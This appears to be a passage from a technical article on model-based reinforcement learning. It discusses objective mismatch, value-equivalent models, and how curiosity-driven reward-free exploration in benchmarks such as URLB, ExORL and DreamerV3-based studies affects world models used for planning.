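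Models that assigned a higher log-likelihood to an expert's transitions tended to yield more reward, with a lot of scatter. For transitions spread over the whole state space, there was no clear trend. Accuracy across the whole state space, which is roughly what curiosity improves, was therefore a poor guide to control. But these models were trained on data that PETS collected while pursuing the task, so the result can't show how well a planner would do with a model trained on broad data.

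Lambert and colleagues also deliberately degraded one good cart model. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the planner's reward without lowering the log-likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the log-likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee good control. The experiment doesn't measure how often such harmful errors occur, though, because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

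One method gives each transition less weight in training the further it lies from the best trajectory. With small datasets, this let the planner learn the cart task from fewer transitions. But the method needs the best trajectory in advance, which an agent rarely has. Performance also dropped when all the data lay too close to that trajectory, because a planner that samples random actions keeps straying from it. So even a planner with a single task needs some variety in its data.

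In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on one shared objective. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's, the model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions look unrealistic. A curious agent would instead seek out those states. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed this and other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and still considered it an open question how best to learn the model.

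### A less accurate model with a better policy

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a planner does need. Choose a list of value functions v that the planner will use. A model with rewards r̂ and probabilities P̂ is *value equivalent* to the environment for that list if

r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

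for every state, action and v on the list, where the sums run over next states s′. (The full definition also allows a restricted set of policies.) The model can be wrong about where an action leads if the average value of the next state comes out right. MuZero's model is value equivalent in a looser sense.

One example has three states, which can stand for the robot being on its dock, to the left of it, or to the right of it. The dock is on a slope, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends on the dock. At each step it applies brake A or brake B, but it may still roll off to the left or the right. If it does, it returns to the dock on the next step.

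The model is too small to store every probability. For each brake, it has to give "stays" and "rolls right" the same number. It can represent brake B exactly, but not brake A:

| | Stays | Rolls left | Rolls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake B, reality and both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Brake A, reality | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Brake A, most likely model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Brake A, model fitted to values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

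Training for log-likelihood gives the model in the "most likely" row. In that model, brake A holds 30% of the time and brake B 40%, so the planner uses brake B. Left and right are equally good, so only the probability of staying affects the value, and fitting the model to values brings the predicted probability of staying as close to 0.6 as the model allows. The planner then correctly uses brake A, which earns the robot about 0.71 per step in the long run, compared with 0.63 for brake B.

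The model that produces the better policy is less accurate by any ordinary measure. It misplaces 50% of the probability for brake A, compared with 30% for the other model, and assigns zero probability to an outcome that happens 40% of the time.

Grimm and colleagues found the same pattern in two small grid environments and the cart task, training on randomly collected data. Models fitted to values gave better policies than models fitted to transitions, especially when the models had little capacity. A model large enough to be accurate everywhere would avoid this tradeoff, but the agent could still take only a limited number of real steps, and curiosity determines where it takes them.

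### When somebody moves the reward

Suppose the designers now want the robot to collect parcels from the left side of the dock, and give it a reward of 1 for every step that ends there. The most likely model gives the correct probabilities of rolling left, 0.4 for brake A and 0.2 for brake B, so its planner uses brake A. In the model fitted to the old values, brake A never leads left, so its planner uses brake B and collects fewer than half as many parcels.

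Grimm and colleagues' theory also covers this case. Adding value functions to the list can shrink the set of models that work for all of them, but never enlarge it. With ten states, each row of the transition table holds ten probabilities, and each value function adds an equation that the row must satisfy. Once the list contains ten linearly independent value functions, only the true table satisfies every equation. A value function that is a weighted sum of others on the list adds no new constraint, so a model for a few closely related tasks can stay simple.

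A designer who knows the task should therefore build the model around it, and otherwise aim for a more accurate model of the environment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly treats the mismatch as often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes. Curiosity helps most when only the reward changes, because the agent has to explore again if the dynamics change too.

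### What to keep from reward-free exploration

Early tests of this idea differed in what the agent carried from exploration into the task. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, with twelve tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent could take up to 2 million steps without task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps.

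Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards, including prediction error, ensemble disagreement and random network distillation (RND). The best methods reached 40–70% of expert performance. In nine of 18 comparisons, longer exploration brought no improvement or made results worse. But these agents were model-free, so they kept the policy, value function and image encoder from exploration and dropped any dynamics model that had supplied the reward.

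ExORL, the method in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022), keeps the transitions an agent records while exploring for a million steps. The researchers label each transition with the reward for a chosen task, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data alone. For the walker, they compared exploratory data with data from an agent that had learned to stand. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. Mixing 25% exploratory data into the task data gave nearly the same performance on new tasks as using exploratory data alone.

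Broader exploration didn't always help. On the robot arm, random actions gave better data than every intrinsic reward, because the curious agents moved the arm outside the workspace, where there was no task reward. ExORL learned its policies without a dynamics model, so it tests whether exploration collects useful data but leaves open whether a model trained on that data is good enough to plan with.

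Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, tested that directly by keeping the world model. They explored with seven intrinsic rewards inside DreamerV2, using camera images, and gave every agent 100,000 frames on the task:

| Agent | Reward-free frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (DrQ-v2) | None | 18% |
| DreamerV2 | None | 28% |
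| Disagreement with a model-free learner | 2 million | 39% |
| Plan2Explore | 2 million | 77% |
| Plan2Explore with their adaptation method | 2 million | 89% |
| Their full method | 2 million | 94% |

Exploring by disagreement helped the agent with a world model far more than the agent without one. The adaptation method always keeps the model and discards the exploring agent's critic, which has learned to value novelty. It keeps the exploring policy only on tasks with frequent reward, because that policy made learning harder on the robot arm. It also combines Dreamer's training in imagination with search at decision time.

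Rajeswar and colleagues then planned with the pretrained model without practice on the task, giving the agent a reward predictor in advance. This agent beat one that had learned from scratch for 100,000 frames, but practice on the task improved the results a great deal. The more the model's predictions changed during practice, the worse the unpractised model had been for planning (a correlation of −0.62), so curiosity had left errors in the model that hurt planning.

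They acknowledge a weakness in the benchmark, which is that the environment is almost identical during exploration and the task. This suits an agent that carries over a model.

### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

The broadest test so far is *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026), which puts 24 intrinsic rewards into a common DreamerV3 framework. Nine are curiosity rewards, based on a predictor's error, uncertainty or progress. Four are entropy rewards, which favour rarely visited states. Eleven are competency rewards, which favour behaviour with distinguishable outcomes, such as skills that an observer could tell apart.

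The experiments combined each reward with three ways of learning the latent state. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's code for the next observation. R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's code for the current observation and discourages redundant features.

As in Plan2Explore, the intrinsic reward trains an exploration policy in imagined rollouts and affects the world model only through the data this policy collects. Imagined rollouts have no observed next state from which to compute prediction error, so a small separate network predicts the next latent state. The reward is the distance between this prediction and the world model's own, which in effect measures disagreement between the two models.

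For the zero-shot test, the researchers recorded task rewards during exploration and used them to train a separate reward predictor, which could not influence the model or the exploration. A new policy then learned the task inside the model. On 25 simulated control tasks, after a million exploration steps with physical state as input, many methods matched agents trained on the task reward.

The results were weaker in Craftax, an image-based survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, and some achievements depend on earlier ones. After 5 million exploration steps, the best method reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit, while plain prediction error did well.

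Keller and colleagues also tested transfer. They let the two-legged walker explore in the standing environment, then trained policies for standing, walking and running in the model learned there. Curious agents generally built more reusable models than an agent that had trained to stand, as in Plan2Explore's earlier test on the cheetah. Reconstruction worked particularly well with camera images, and R2-Dreamer could do well with physical state. In a simulated kitchen, the models worked for only some of the tasks. RND always succeeded with the microwave, but no method could open the hinged cabinet.

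Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity with reconstruction is the strongest recipe overall. Their ranking somewhat favours curiosity, because each family's score is the average of its best four rewards. Curiosity had nine candidates and entropy had four, so the averages included entropy's weakest rewards but left out curiosity's. They also used the same results to choose the best four and to compare the families.

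### What 500,000 steps of practice bought

For the adaptation test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and its store of recent experience, but replaced the policy, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones. They trained these new components briefly in the frozen model. The agent then practised the real task while the model continued to learn.

In Craftax, the best agent, which was pretrained, scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice on the task, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, about six times as many.

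That comparison leaves out the 5 million exploration steps, as Keller and colleagues state in their appendix. The curious agent took fewer task-directed steps than the agent trained from scratch, but with exploration included it took 5.5 million steps, 77% more.

Pretraining could save steps overall if the model were reused for several tasks. If each new task needed 500,000 steps with the pretrained model and 3.1 million without it, two tasks would take 6.0 million steps including pretraining, against 6.2 million without it, and three would take 6.5 million against 9.3 million. This assumes that the agent without pretraining starts afresh on each task, though it could also keep its model. The study used a single reward function in Craftax, so it did not test the saving over several tasks. The 3.1 million figure is also approximate, because it comes from comparing the score of a policy that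 always took its preferred action with the learning curve of policies that chose partly at random.

### Never Give Up

The reward behind the Craftax result is *Never Give Up*, which Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020. It multiplies two measures of novelty:

r = 0.3 × (novelty within the episode) × (novelty over the whole of training, capped at 5)

Novelty within the episode is high when a state differs from the states just before it. This comparison uses features from an inverse model, which emphasise what the agent's actions affect. Novelty over all of training is the RND error.

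Suppose the agent enters a cave it has never seen, with a novelty of 0.5 within the episode and 4 over training, and earns a reward of 0.6. If it stays there, the within-episode novelty might fall to 0.05 and the reward to 0.06, so it has a reason to move on. Hundreds of episodes later, when the novelty over training has fallen to 1, entering the cave earns 0.15.

Neither factor is the prediction error of a dynamics model. The best Craftax result is therefore evidence for exploring before the task, and much weaker evidence for drawing reward from the model that the planner will use. Other averages in the study point the same way. They cover nine settings, made up of the walker with physical state, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three kinds of latent state:

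| Reward | What it measures | Average gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Distance to the nearest recorded states | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Two kinds of novelty | 23.8% |
| RND | Error in copying a random network | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance of dynamics predictions | 19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Error of a dynamics prediction | 17.7% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | The same error, in features from an inverse model | 12.8% |

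The gain is the improvement over an agent trained from scratch with the same amount of practice, as a share of the task-trained score. The gaps between neighbouring rows are small and the settings are very different, so the exact order means little. But the table gives no evidence that a dynamics model is useful only if the reward comes from it.

Keller and colleagues suspect that Never Give Up does well in Craftax because it tracks novelty over both short and long periods, which adds to the world model's memory. That is plausible for a game where progress depends on earlier discoveries. In their version, however, the agent trains its exploration policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, and the short-term memory covers at most those 15 steps.

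### Too much practice in imagination

Keller and colleagues tested how long a policy should train inside a frozen model before moving to the real task. They compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates, averaging over seven of the best rewards. For the walker with camera images, more updates improved both the zero-shot score and the score after adaptation.

In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the zero-shot score but lowered the score after adaptation. With 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped rising and adaptation became much worse.

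Their explanation is that the Craftax model is accurate about familiar states but inaccurate about the transitions that lead to further progress. Long training in the model reinforces behaviour that works in familiar states so strongly that the policy is slow to try anything else. The walker has less to discover because its body obeys the same physics whether it stands or runs.

This fits the maze planner that exploited its model's errors when it optimised for too long. But the Craftax result could have a simpler cause. A network trained for a long time on a narrow set of situations may learn slowly afterwards, even if the model predicted them accurately. Running the same comparison with the real simulator in place of the learned model would separate the two explanations. If long training still harmed adaptation, model error would not be the cause.

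### Noise, robots and a fair count of steps

Prediction error did well in Keller and colleagues' tests, but they did not add noise to any environment, and prediction error is the reward that a noisy television misleads most. Noise could also change which latent state works best, since a model that reconstructs its observations has to use capacity on the television's picture. Rajeswar and colleagues added delays, randomness and sensor faults, and pretraining still helped. But they added these disturbances only for the task, after the agent had explored the clean environment, so they did not test whether a curious agent would get stuck on noise while exploring.

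The study also ran entirely in simulation, and Keller and colleagues list transfer to real robots as future work. ALAN combined disagreement with planning on a real arm, but its scores are weak evidence of how well its model could support planning.

To find out whether curiosity builds a better model for planning, researchers would have to give every agent the same total number of real steps, say 5.5 million, and vary how the agent spends them:

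- It pursues one task from the first step.
- It explores with a reward from its dynamics model, then practises the task.
- It explores with a novelty reward that uses no dynamics model, then practises.
- It acts at random, then practises.

The researchers would then freeze each model and run the same planner with it on the original task and a dozen others that the agents had never encountered. Half the runs would include a television. For each task, they would measure the model's error along the best route separately from its average error over the whole environment.

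If the agent that pursued one task did better than the curious agents on that task but worse on the others, the choice between them would depend on how many tasks a designer expects, and the experiment would show how many are needed to favor curiosity. If instead the curious models had the lowest average error but didn't plan better on the new tasks, objective mismatch would be the main obstacle, and exploring agents would need some hint of what the tasks will be, even a rough list.
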